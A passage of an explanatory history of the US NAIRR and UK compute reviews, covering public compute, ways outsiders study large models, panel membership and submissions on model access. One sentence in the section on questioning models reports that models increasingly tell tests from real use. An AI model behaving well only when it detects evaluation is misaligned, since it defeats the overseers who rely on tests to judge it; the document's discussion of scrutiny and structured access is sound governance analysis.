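# Public compute and the study of large AI models: the US and UK reviews of 2021 to 2023

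## Compute, large models and what it takes to study one

Public compute is computing power that a state pays for or arranges and then allocates to users for public purposes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, includes time on a national supercomputer, chips for a university and vouchers for commercial cloud services. Governments have long bought supercomputers for weather forecasters and physicists. Around 2020, leading AI work came to depend on more computing power than universities had, and the US and UK governments asked what they should do about it. New public machines might let academics and officials examine the most powerful AI models, which a few companies build and control. They might also give researchers a shared tool for whatever they wished to study.

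In the United States, a task force of experts from government, universities and private organisations began work in June 2021 on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It published an interim report in May 2022 and its final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. The UK government launched its own inquiry on 13 June 2022 under Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google research executive. His panel of five published the *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (the UK review) on 6 March 2023.

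### The basic terms

Compute is computing power on a scale beyond everyday computers, along with the processors, memory, storage and network that supply it. An accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images. Nvidia's A100 was the standard high-end accelerator when the two panels were working.

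A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to turn an input into an output without changing them. Training takes an enormous amount of compute once, while inference takes a little each time and adds up with use. The balance has shifted toward inference since the reviews. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now improve results by letting a model use more compute while it works out an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and look inside it, which is why companies guard them.

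A large model is one whose training took so much compute that few organisations could build it. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) is the usual example from the period. A frontier model is a large model at or near the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at performance no more than a year behind the best. Models lose frontier status as better ones appear, as GPT-3 did long ago.

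### Four ways to study a large model

Someone outside the company that built a large model can learn about it in four ways, each with different obstacles.

| Way of studying | Compute the outsider must have | Weights | Company's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a comparable model | Hundreds of accelerators for months | The outsider makes new ones | Not needed |
| Adapt an existing model | Moderate | Needed, unless the company adapts the model on request | Needed if the weights are not public |
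| Inspect its internals | Enough to run the model | Needed, or very deep access | Needed if the weights are not public |
| Question it through a company's interface | Very little | Not needed | Needed, though often just an account |

Researchers can train a comparable model without any company's cooperation, but doing so takes a great deal of public money. French researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model, on 384 A100 GPUs of the public supercomputer Jean Zay, in a run that lasted four months according to the UK review. Such a team also needs engineers who can keep the machines working together and repair a run when hardware fails. Because the team controls the whole process, it can choose the data and trace how they shape the finished model's behaviour. But the team is studying its own model, which may lack a dangerous ability that a company's model gets from private data or methods.

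Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it gains a skill or loses a habit. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), which proposes outside checks on large language models, treats fine-tuning as necessary for red-teamers, the testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, because ordinary use does not bring out everything a model can do. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, but it also requires either the model's weights or a company willing to do the work on its own machines, which is harder to obtain.

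To inspect a model's internals, a researcher runs it, records the numbers it computes between input and output, called activations, and tries to work out what they represent. Access to a model ranges from black-box, where the researcher sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box, where the internals are open to view. Handing over the weights gives white-box access, but it also lets the recipient copy the model. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes two ways to avoid this. The researcher could send the developer an analysis program to run, and the developer could return the results. Or the developer could grant deeper access to approved researchers who agree not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. Structured access has since become the general name for letting chosen users work with a model under set conditions without giving them the weights. These researchers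 need the developer's permission, but they don't need the weights or most of the compute, because the model runs on the developer's machines.

When companies publish a model's weights, academics take them up quickly. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and researchers could study it without a machine capable of training it. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that the number of papers studying BERT or its close relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

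Questioning a model through the company's interface needs the least equipment. Serious testing takes a very large number of automated queries, but these run on the company's accelerators. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) judged that the interfaces then on offer lacked the depth and flexibility for much evaluation work. Safeguards may hide what the model could do without them, and a company can withdraw an older model while outsiders are still studying it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour under questioning weaker evidence than it used to be.

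Companies still rarely give outside researchers deeper access to their models. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. They also found that companies that allowed more did so through individual contracts and had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes white-box access as experimental, a step beyond the best current practice.

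Public compute therefore helps most with training a comparable model, where it removes the main obstacle. It helps with adapting and inspecting a model only once somebody has released or lent the weights, and it makes little difference to questioning a model through an interface. In 2021 a government could have bought ten thousand accelerators for its professors, but they would still have needed OpenAI's consent to look inside GPT-3.

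### The gap behind the reviews

Both panels nevertheless started from a shortage of compute. The UK panel listed 984 A100 GPUs available to researchers in the country: 456 in a system called Tursa, 320 in Wilkes3 and 208 in Baskerville. OpenAI had used 10,000 GPUs in 2020, and Meta had used 21,400 A100s in 2022, about 22 times as many as the three UK systems combined.

The comparison is rough. The UK review does not give the type of OpenAI's GPUs, and its total leaves out 504 older-generation chips at another British facility. In other respects the count overstates British capacity. The companies used their accelerators only for AI, whereas Tursa belonged to a facility that also serves theoretical research. The 984 British chips were also spread over three systems, and a single large training run needs its chips in one place with fast links between them. The systems had little spare time.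 Baskerville ran at an average of 82% of capacity in 2022, and anything over 80% is close to full in practice. The facility that houses Wilkes3 had allocated all its time six months ahead. Public machines abroad were larger, with 14,000 A100s in Italy's Leonardo and 6,000 in the American Perlmutter, though AI researchers shared those with other sciences.

The panel illustrated the effects of the shortage with a chemistry project. Researchers from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind had devised a way to use neural networks to approximate the equation that governs the behaviour of molecules. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours and got them from a German supercomputer, because no British public facility was big enough and commercial cloud services were too expensive and lacked suitable links between accelerators. The project used AI as a scientific tool and did not involve examining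 a company's model.

The Task Force described the American problem as an "access divide" separating well-resourced companies and universities from everyone else. Besiroglu and colleagues later measured one part of this divide with a data set of 650 notable models. Among the quarter of models that used the most training compute for their time, the share built by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters (roughly, weights) that appeared in 2022, industry laboratories working alone built 16 and academic institutions working alone built one.

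Those figures do not directly measure unmet need. The same researchers attribute the divide partly to money, but also to a lack of specialist engineers in universities and to close ties between AI companies and cloud providers. They add that academics work on more varied problems, many of which do not need much compute.

The gap has widened since. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or nearly 17-fold every two years, so a public machine sized for one year's frontier model is soon too small for newer ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably held the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic alone probably held more than 1 million. The H100 is the A100's more powerful successor.

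### Scrutiny or research infrastructure

A shortage of accelerators affects both chemists and safety testers, so the shortage alone does not show what a government wants from public compute. Here, scrutiny means independent testing or inspection of a model to find out what it can do and what harm it may cause. Research infrastructure means shared equipment and services that researchers use for questions they choose themselves.

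Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that companies will scrutinise their own AI products enough, because customers and regulators struggle to judge the risks and being first to market is profitable. They grant that a company gains from finding flaws in its product and can watch it in mass use, as no university can. Academics, however, work at a distance from the product and expect to publish. Their example is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, one of whom, a Google employee, reportedly lost their job over it. The UK panel made the link to compute in passing, remarking that researchers who depend on industrial partners for compute lose independence, which has consequences for oversight and safety.

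Universities can use equipment meant for general research to scrutinise large AI models, and the two purposes overlap in any real programme. Five questions help to show which purpose a given resource mainly serves.

1. What is its stated purpose? US law defined the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students computational resources, data, educational tools and support, a definition with no mention of testing anyone's model. A programme can have both aims. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public compute to favour work on understanding and scrutinising large models, and also work on neglected tropical diseases. The point to look for is which aim has first call.

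2. Who may use it? A resource open to students, small firms and scientists in every field looks like infrastructure. One built for scrutiny would have to admit government testers or approved auditors, and might admit few others. Academics could belong to either group.

3. How does it allocate time? Competitions on scientific merit serve whatever questions researchers bring. A tester may need a large block of time for one particular model at short notice, before the company releases it. The UK panel observed that the existing system for national facilities favoured excellent science over work directed at a mission.

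4. Can users examine companies' models on it? For models with unpublished weights this depends on agreements with the companies, whatever the size of the machine. Besiroglu and colleagues thought the NAIRR well placed to set standard terms for structured access, and the UK panel touched on the idea in a sentence.

5. Who acts on the findings? The author of a journal article has no power over the company whose model it criticises. Brundage and colleagues, who want a system of professional audits, would have auditors give their full reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator, with a shorter version for the public. Where no official or board has a duty to read the results, a finding of danger changes something only if the company chooses to respond.

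## How the two reviews were commissioned and what they were asked, 2020 to 2022

### A university's proposal

The American review grew out of a campaign by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, proposed a National Research Cloud in 2019 and made the full case the following March in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They wrote that academics lacked the computing power and good data that advanced AI research needs. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena, and no academic could spend that much on a single project. Companies and government agencies held most of the large data sets. The cloud would offer academics affordable computing, government data in a secure setting, and expert help.

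Li and Etchemendy worried about American competitiveness and about who would get to do AI research. They gave two examples of what the cloud might make possible: researchers could study health records from programmes such as Medicare to improve care and lower its cost, and they could use government weather data to help forecast crop yields. Neither example involves looking inside a company's model. Li and Etchemendy objected that only a few companies could afford the work, and they proposed giving others the same tools.

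The presidents and provosts of 22 universities agreed to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress, but Stanford held it back when the pandemic struck. In industry, Amazon's cloud division, Google and Mozilla supported a bill to set up a task force, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Amazon and Google sell cloud computing and could expect some of the business.

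### What Congress asked for

Congress passed the measure in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the annual defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, defines the NAIRR as a system that gives "researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" access to compute. Besides educational tools and support, the definition includes publicly available data sets that are ready for AI work and "co-located" with the compute, so that researchers need not move huge files to use them.

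In the Act, Congress directed the Task Force to investigate whether such a resource was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for it. The roadmap had to cover nine matters.

1. Goals for the resource and measures of its success.
2. Ownership and administration, including a responsible agency and a structure for oversight and decisions.
3. A model of governance and oversight for setting direction, choosing programmes and allocating resources.
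4. The capabilities that a shared computing infrastructure needs, such as access control, curated data, educational tools and a user portal.
5. Barriers to the use of good government data, with solutions.
6. Security requirements for the resource and the research done on it, with a framework for controlling access.
7. Requirements for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
8. A plan for sustaining the resource with federal money and private partnerships.
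9. Agency roles, responsibilities and milestones.

None of the nine items in this list covers testing, auditing or the safety of a model that a company has built. The clauses on security and civil rights come closest, but they concern the NAIRR itself and the research done on it. The word "oversight" occurs twice, both times referring to the management of the NAIRR. The list was a minimum, however, so the Task Force could add such a subject.

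Congress did deal with those subjects elsewhere in the Act. It set up a separate National AI Advisory Committee (U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2020). The committee's duties included advising the President on whether the government's AI programme dealt adequately with safety and ethics, and on accountability, including the oversight of AI systems through regulation and other means. Congress also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, two years to work on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI (U.S. Code, 2021).

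The Act comes closest to providing for scrutiny of AI systems in its section on National AI Research Institutes, a network of grant-funded centres. An institute may spend its award on testbeds where users can evaluate AI systems before deployment, and on giving researchers access to compute. Congress put compute and pre-deployment evaluation in one programme here, but left evaluation out of the NAIRR's charge a few pages earlier. That is fair evidence that the drafters did not think of the NAIRR as a testing facility. It is weaker evidence that they would have objected to using it as one, because one of the Act's four general purposes was to lead the world in trustworthy AI in the public and private sectors.

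The Biden administration kept to the same division of labour when it launched the Task Force on 10 June 2021, about six weeks after the legal deadline for appointing its members. The White House announcement, *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021), described the NAIRR as "a shared research infrastructure" that would promote innovation and prosperity. Eric Lander, the President's science adviser, looked forward to "the next breakthroughs in science and technology". In the same statement, the administration left societal, ethical, legal, safety and security matters to the Advisory Committee, which it had not yet appointed.

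The Task Force had no power to build anything. It had to submit two reports to Congress and the President, and the second, due by November 2022, was two months late. The law dissolved the Task Force 90 days after that report.

### Stanford's blueprint

Four months into the Task Force's work, Stanford published a detailed design, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021). HAI had commissioned it from a team of students, staff and faculty at Stanford Law School, who spent six months on it. It begins with whether the government should build its own machines or rent them. Owning hardware costs less when users keep it busy almost all the time, but commercial clouds are quicker to expand and AI researchers already know their software. The team recommended subsidising cloud services immediately while piloting publicly owned machines to see whether they could take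 over some of the work.

University faculty who lead research projects, and their students, would get access first. Each user would get a basic allowance of compute and could apply for more through a short grant process. Government agencies could also take part if they contributed valuable unreleased data. These rules suited many small academic projects. Anyone wanting to run or retrain a large model would probably have had to apply for an exceptional grant, and a regulator with no data to offer would not have qualified as an agency user.

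Most of the argument for the cloud concerned the health of academic research. In 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into universities as into industry, but ten years later two-thirds went into industry and fewer than a quarter into academia. Ho and colleagues also saw a benefit in strengthening the government's "internal capacity to develop, test, and hold AI systems accountable". This is closer to scrutiny of AI systems than anything in the Task Force's charge. Its scope is unclear, though, because the same sentence is about cutting the cost of "core governance functions", which suggests AI that agencies use in their own work. The blueprint's rules on access did not build on the idea.

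Ho and colleagues disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the Task Force legislation and that Russell Wald, one of the four main authors, had built the coalition behind it. They also disclosed that HAI received money or cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, but stated that no donor had any part in the research. Li, who had lectured to the class, was by then a member of the Task Force.

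Some of the Stanford team later responded in The Hill to two objections, both of which they called mistaken. Sceptics of the big technology companies feared that a research cloud would strengthen those companies. Free-market critics thought the government was taking too active a role and wanted private technology companies to provide academics with cloud credits instead. The sceptics' concern is relevant to the scrutiny of AI models, because a professor studying Google's models on rented machines might be renting them from Google.

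### The British route

The UK review grew out of earlier work on supercomputers. In 2021 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published *Large-scale computing: the case for greater UK coordination*. It found a "strong case for continued public investment", as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, but also a need for better planning and collaboration. The country was short of people to design, run and program the machines, from system architects to software engineers. The UK panel later used the report's definition of compute. In September 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took over coordinating policy on large-scale computing, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament.

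The government published its National AI Strategy in the same month. It aimed to invest in the long-term needs of the AI sector, spread the benefits of AI across industries and regions, and govern the technology well. The investment plans, which were separate from those for governance, included a promise to study how much compute the country needed for AI innovation, commercialisation and deployment.

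Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the compute review in his 2022 Spring Statement and launched it at London Tech Week that June. According to the UK government's *Chancellor launches review of UK's advanced computing at London Tech Week*, Ghahramani was to work out the UK's compute needs over the next decade and find cost-effective ways of giving researchers and industry internationally competitive access. He was also to judge what compute could contribute to the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 statement of security and foreign policy, and to its ambition of making Britain a "Science Superpower" by the end of the decade. He would report to the Chancellor and the Secretary of State at DCMS.

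The UK review's terms of reference went well beyond university research, but the added scope was about helping business. The review would treat compute as a "strategic, all-encompassing resource" rather than "simply a system for research", and ask what the whole economy would need. According to the passages quoted in The Stack, it would consider whether the government had good reason to intervene in compute markets, what other countries did, and whether the state should provide compute itself or act on the market in some other way. It would also cover access, design and security, and the sectors with the greatest need.

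DCMS then asked the public for evidence. The Stack's *HMG wants your views on the "future of compute"* lists the 12 questions, most of them about demand, supply, ownership and procurement. Question 7 was about the risks of the "increasingly widespread use of compute" and how to reduce them. It did not mention AI, and a respondent could have answered it by writing about cyberattacks or dependence on foreign suppliers, but some groups used it to raise concerns about large models. Submissions closed on 5 August 2022.

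### The mandates side by side

| Subject | US: the charge in the 2020 Act | UK: the goals, the quoted terms of reference and the call for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Judge whether a shared resource is feasible and advisable, and plan it | Estimate compute needs for ten years and find ways to meet them |
| Intended users | Researchers and students in all fields | Researchers and industry, with needs across the economy in view |
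| Data | Data sets placed with the compute, and better use of government data | No clause |
| Security | Security of the resource and of research on it | A theme of the review |
| Privacy and civil rights | Requirements for the resource and its research | No clause |
| Oversight | Of the resource's own management | No clause |
| Risks | No general clause | One question on the risks of wider compute use |
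| Testing, auditing or safety of companies' models | No clause | No clause |

Congress included data in its definition of the NAIRR, while the UK panel later treated data as outside its remit. The difference matters for scrutiny because testing whether a model works fairly on medical records, for example, requires suitable records as well as computing power.

Timing partly explains why neither document discusses companies' models. Congress wrote its charge in 2020, the year of GPT-3, when few people outside OpenAI could use the model, and Sunak launched the UK review more than five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Outside testing could be missing from both documents without anyone having considered and rejected it. But the 2020 Act shows that Congress had already thought about evaluating AI before deployment, and Britain's AI strategy had a strand on governance.

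### Who sat on the panels

The Act set the Task Force at 12 members, all "technical experts in artificial intelligence or related subjects", with four seats each for federal agencies, universities and private organisations. The White House did not state which kind of seat each member held, but the affiliations it listed make it possible to sort them into the three groups. The source for the British panel is the UK government's *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review*, of September 2022.

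| Panel | Members and their affiliations when appointed |
|---|---|
| US, government | Erwin Gianchandani, National Science Foundation, and Lynne Parker, White House science policy office (co-chairs); Frederick Streitz, Department of Energy; Elham Tabassi, NIST |
| US, universities | Julia Lane, New York University; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford; Michael Norman, University of California, San Diego; Dan Stanzione, University of Texas at Austin |
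| US, private organisations | Daniela Braga, DefinedCrowd; Mark Dean, retired, formerly of IBM and the University of Tennessee; Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI; Andrew Moore, Google |
| UK | Zoubin Ghahramani, University of Cambridge and Google (chair); Sue Daley, techUK; Shaheen Sayed, Accenture; Graham Spittle, University of Edinburgh; Anne Trefethen, University of Oxford |

Both co-chairs of the Task Force left before it finished its work. Manish Parashar, who headed the National Science Foundation's office for advanced computing infrastructure, replaced Gianchandani in October 2021. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the White House replaced Parker in August 2022.

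Several members had spent their careers working with large shared computers. Stanzione ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and the final report of the NAIRR Task Force lists Streitz as chief computational scientist at Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory. Trefethen researched algorithms for high-performance computers. They were an obvious choice for panels that had to plan computing facilities. No member came from an organisation that mainly audited AI systems or defended civil liberties, although the Act required the Task Force to consult civil rights and disability rights groups.

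Google had a senior employee on each panel. Moore was a vice president in its cloud business. Ghahramani was a vice president of research and directed Google Brain, one of its main AI research groups. Google had an interest in the outcome because it might supply public compute and, as a builder of large models, might come under scrutiny. Ghahramani's position was more influential because he led his review, while Moore was one of 12 members of the Task Force, which officials chaired.

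The minister responsible, Damian Collins, gave the official reasons for the British appointments in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Future of Compute Review* (2022). He said the government had chosen Ghahramani for his standing in computer science and his experience in both the public and private sectors. The other four were to provide "high level oversight and quality assurance" of the evidence, and all five would be unpaid. The government announced the four about a month after the call for evidence closed, so they probably had little influence on its questions.

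Tabassi's appointment could equally reflect an interest in scrutiny or an ordinary wish to include the main agencies. She worked for NIST, which Congress had told to prepare the risk management framework. But the Act required the four government members to come from the committee that coordinated federal AI programmes, and it separately instructed the Task Force to consult NIST.

Membership shows which kinds of knowledge the two governments thought the work needed and which employers had a stake in the results, but not what any member wanted. The clearest case is Li, who had campaigned for the cloud and then helped to judge whether it was advisable. That is a reason to discount her verdict on whether to build it, but it is little evidence of what she thought people should use it for. Similarly, a Google executive might have resisted outside testing, or might have known better than anyone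 how to arrange it.

To show that Google's presence steered either panel away from companies' models, a critic would need more direct evidence, such as a proposal that a member opposed and the panel then dropped. The Task Force's records are the better place to look because it held 11 public meetings and voted on both of its reports in public, although members could also have settled matters in private beforehand.

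## What outside groups asked the reviews to do about large models, 2021 to 2022

Neither panel had instructions to consider outside testing of companies' models, but both governments asked the public for advice, and some respondents raised the subject. In the US, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science policy office (OSTP) invited comments between July and October 2021. The 84 responses appear in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). The Task Force's co-chairs announced the publication of these responses that October, about seven months before the interim report, according to the White House's *Readout of the Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2021). The interim report drew 23 more responses, which appear in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial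 Findings and Recommendations* (2022). The British call for evidence closed on 5 August 2022, seven months before the UK review came out.

Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, wanted the NAIRR to evaluate researchers' models rather than companies' models. Researchers would submit models, train them on shared problems in fields such as cancer biology and climate science, and compare the results. Its precedents were ImageNet, an image-recognition competition, and a long-running project in which climate scientists compare their simulations. This would show which method works best on a scientific problem. Accenture, the consulting firm, thought access to good data should come before compute.

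### Anthropic's 100,000 GPUs

Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, said in its response to the Task Force on 30 September 2021 that its researchers had several GPUs each, while in university laboratories several researchers sometimes shared one. It expected training costs to rise until only a handful of organisations, most of them companies, could build the largest models. It therefore proposed judging the NAIRR partly by whether academics could build models that matched industry's in training compute and data, which would let them replicate "(and therefore, critique and analyze)" companies' systems.

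Researchers can use a replica of a large model to criticise the original on some questions but not others. If a university team trains a model of GPT-3's size on similar web text and finds that it produces slurs about a religious group, OpenAI's model probably does too, because both learned from the same kind of text. The team would learn much less about the filters that OpenAI puts around its product.

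Anthropic compared national facilities abroad before suggesting a size for the NAIRR. Australia's had 640 GPUs. Canada's had 2,610 in 2021 and could grant researchers only 22% of the GPUs they asked for. Anthropic wrote that a "truly competitive" NAIRR might offer the equivalent of 100,000 A100s, along with a million ordinary processors. The GPU figure is about 38 times Canada's total and nearly five times what Meta used in 2022. Anthropic called this an ideal that the government would probably reach only "well into the future". To put the cost in perspective, it noted that the leading American providers of digital infrastructure had spent nearly $97 billion on capital projects in 2020.

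In the UK government's review of March 2023, the panel wrote that Anthropic had recently suggested that the American public sector "would need" about 100,000 top-grade GPUs to compete with private laboratories. The panel left out Anthropic's qualification, so a distant ideal reads like a current requirement. It did make clear that the figure was for the United States, and nobody had proposed it for Britain.

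Anthropic wanted most of the capacity to serve whatever academics chose to study. About 70% of the funds would go to an open competition for researchers at any American academic institution, and the other 30% to ten or fewer very large projects. A tenth of all grant money would go to researchers who had never received a NAIRR grant. Researchers would propose the topics themselves, although the NAIRR might work with the NSF to pick a few areas, such as AI and climate change, for the largest projects.

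The 30% share would have made replication possible. Anthropic suggested it for the first year, when the NAIRR would have been far smaller than 100,000 GPUs. At full size, the same rule would have given ten projects an average of 3,000 GPUs each, about eight times the number that trained BLOOM. But the proposal did not reserve any of those projects for examining industry's models.

Anthropic also suggested that the government could follow where AI research was heading by recording what researchers wanted to do with large amounts of compute. The government could use the NAIRR to develop tests for the robustness, fairness and bias of AI systems too, but Anthropic suggested this only for systems built on the NAIRR. Anthropic did not propose that companies, itself included, should open their models to researchers. For hardware, it recommended renting from American cloud providers and borrowing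 Department of Energy supercomputers, and it advised against building a new government cloud.

### The objection from AI Now and Data & Society

A day later, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, gave the Task Force the opposite advice. Their published submission, *Democratize AI?*, urged it to recommend against shared research infrastructure altogether. The institutes attributed recent progress in AI to the computing power, web data and money that a few companies had accumulated. They argued that no public institution could soon build and maintain anything comparable, because the companies also supplied the software tools that researchers use. As evidence of where the plan was heading, they quoted John Etchemendy, one of the two directors who had proposed the research cloud. He had told *Science* that building a supercomputer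 centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years.

The government would therefore have to license the infrastructure from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and similar firms. Public money would then strengthen the companies whose dominance the research cloud was supposed to offset, and make them harder for regulators and the public to check. Anthropic's advice to rent from cloud providers fits that prediction.

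The two institutes also objected to the kind of research that the NAIRR would encourage. Large language models repeat the prejudices in their training data, and training them uses a lot of energy. Lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had done much of the work that exposed such harms, and they rarely needed accelerators. AI Now and Data & Society feared that companies could take models that academics had built with public money and use them commercially without telling anyone. They wanted the government to expand the NSF's AI research institutes and stop companies from co-funding them. They also proposed scholarships for underrepresented students, posts for social scientists inside federal agencies, and forums where people harmed by AI systems could influence their design and use.

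Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, supported audits of companies' systems but called auditing and oversight "just the floor" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. She said the public should also ask whether it accepted the surveillance and concentrated power behind the systems. On this view, giving professors GPUs is a poor way to hold companies to account. Checking whether a welfare agency's software treats claimants fairly, for instance, requires the agency's records and the claimants' testimony more than compute. The argument is weaker for a model such as GPT-3, because researchers also need to find out what it can do, and some of that work takes a lot of compute.

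In *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill, four members of the Stanford team defended the research cloud. They replied that power over AI research was already concentrated and would become more so without a research cloud. Companies can steer or veto their employees' research, and the four gave the example of Facebook dismissing its own studies on the harm Instagram did to teenage girls. They thought the cloud would let more people "develop, interrogate, or audit AI systems", including social scientists and humanities scholars. Many universities had found commercial cloud services three to eight times as expensive as their own machines, and the four repeated the blueprint's advice to start with cloud credits while building public systems.

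This answers the criticism about entrenchment only if the public machines are built. Otherwise, the credits become a permanent payment to the cloud companies, as AI Now and Data & Society had predicted.

Google and IBM replied differently in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, arguing that no company would have a monopoly if the NAIRR drew on several providers. Andrew Moore, who spoke for Google and also sat on the Task Force, said that none of the large AI companies thought a single firm should supply academia. But the two institutes had complained about a handful of companies as a group, and splitting the contract among Google, Amazon and Microsoft would still pay that group. Moore also wanted researchers to criticise existing and potential uses of AI, and credited academics with changing the debate on predictive policing by exposing bias in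 the algorithms. This was useful outside scrutiny, but the software was much smaller than a large language model.

The dispute continued after the Task Force ended. Sarah Myers West, who had signed the 2021 submission, was still sceptical of the NAIRR after its pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

### Offering existing models through public compute

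In spring 2022, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* suggested a cheaper way for the NAIRR to support scrutiny. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane wrote the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford non-profit that studies how societies should manage advanced AI. It argued that a public compute fund should give researchers access to large pre-trained models as well as machines. These models have already been trained at great expense, and others can adapt them to many tasks. Researchers would reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. The British submissions would also draw on Shevlane's work on structured access.

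The three expected academics to depend more and more on such access, and gave five reasons.

- Training a leading model cost too much for small budgets.
- Studying a finished model cost very little by comparison.
- Developers had good reasons not to hand out copies, because copying makes a model harder to sell and its misuse harder to prevent.
- Using a model through a well-designed API takes far less engineering skill than running it oneself.
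- Academics were well placed to examine models, since many of them choose university work in order to understand things, and some already distrust the profit motive in private laboratories.

The three put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, based on an outside estimate, and that of training PaLM, Google's new language model, at $9 million to $17 million. By contrast, they estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of compute. They assumed 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 10,000 answers of the same length, which would cost $24 at OpenAI's price of $0.06 per thousand tokens. For about $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training DeepMind's Gopher model once, the government could give each of some 19,000 American PhD students in AI $500 of compute, five times the $100 upper estimate for the bias study.

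That comparison covers only research done by asking a model questions. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted the platform to support work on a model's internals, fine-tuning, and side-by-side comparison of several models. The NAIRR would host some models and connect researchers to other models on the developers' machines, and researchers could use their NAIRR allowance for either.

According to the paper, the hardest part would be persuading developers to take part. A company might agree because outsiders would find flaws in its model, or because the public would trust safety claims more after independent researchers had checked them. The NAIRR could also pay companies and promise strong security for their trade secrets. It could make sharing through the platform the norm for models that academics trained on the NAIRR. The government could require access to its own high-stakes models. Since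 academics would share most willingly, the paper suggested starting with their models and approaching companies once the platform worked.

However, companies had little incentive to take part. The proposal would have given them a single public body to deal with, but it left the choice to them. A firm that was confident in its model could commission a friendly assessment instead, and one with doubts had good reason to stay out.

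A public platform would still have been useful to researchers, even though OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3 and academics had used it in dozens of papers. A commercial interface offers only what its owner decides to offer. A public platform could have added deeper functions, models with no commercial interface, and a budget for students who had none. It could also have helped academics share large models they trained on the NAIRR without publishing the weights, which would let anyone misuse them. Through the platform's API, the NAIRR could have made risky models available only to researchers who applied for them, and watched for signs of abuse such as the mass production of political text.

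GovAI submitted the proposal to the Task Force on 30 June 2022. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) recommended creating an API platform, allowing compute budgets to be spent on it, and looking for ways to bring companies in. The Task Force therefore had a specific design for examining companies' models about seven months before its final report. GovAI (2023) made the same request in Britain after the UK review appeared.

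### GovAI's answer to the UK review

Heim and Anderljung also answered the British call for evidence, on its last day. Their response to the UK review (2022) begins with the growth in compute used to train notable AI systems, which had doubled about every six months and risen 55-million-fold in 12 years. Models tend to perform better when trained with more compute. A more capable model has more uses, good and bad, and so can do more harm through accident or misuse. Training compute is therefore a rough but measurable guide to how much care a model needs. They chose it partly because there was no agreed way to measure data quality, the other main influence on performance.

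They then turned to academic research. A private laboratory had built every AI system that set a new record for training compute since 2016. Academics also struggled to use large models after others had built them. BLOOM needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run, and a suitable Nvidia machine had cost more than $199,000 at its release. (That machine holds eight A100s, so at the same price Anthropic's 100,000 GPUs would have cost about $2.5 billion, before any discount and without buildings or electricity.)

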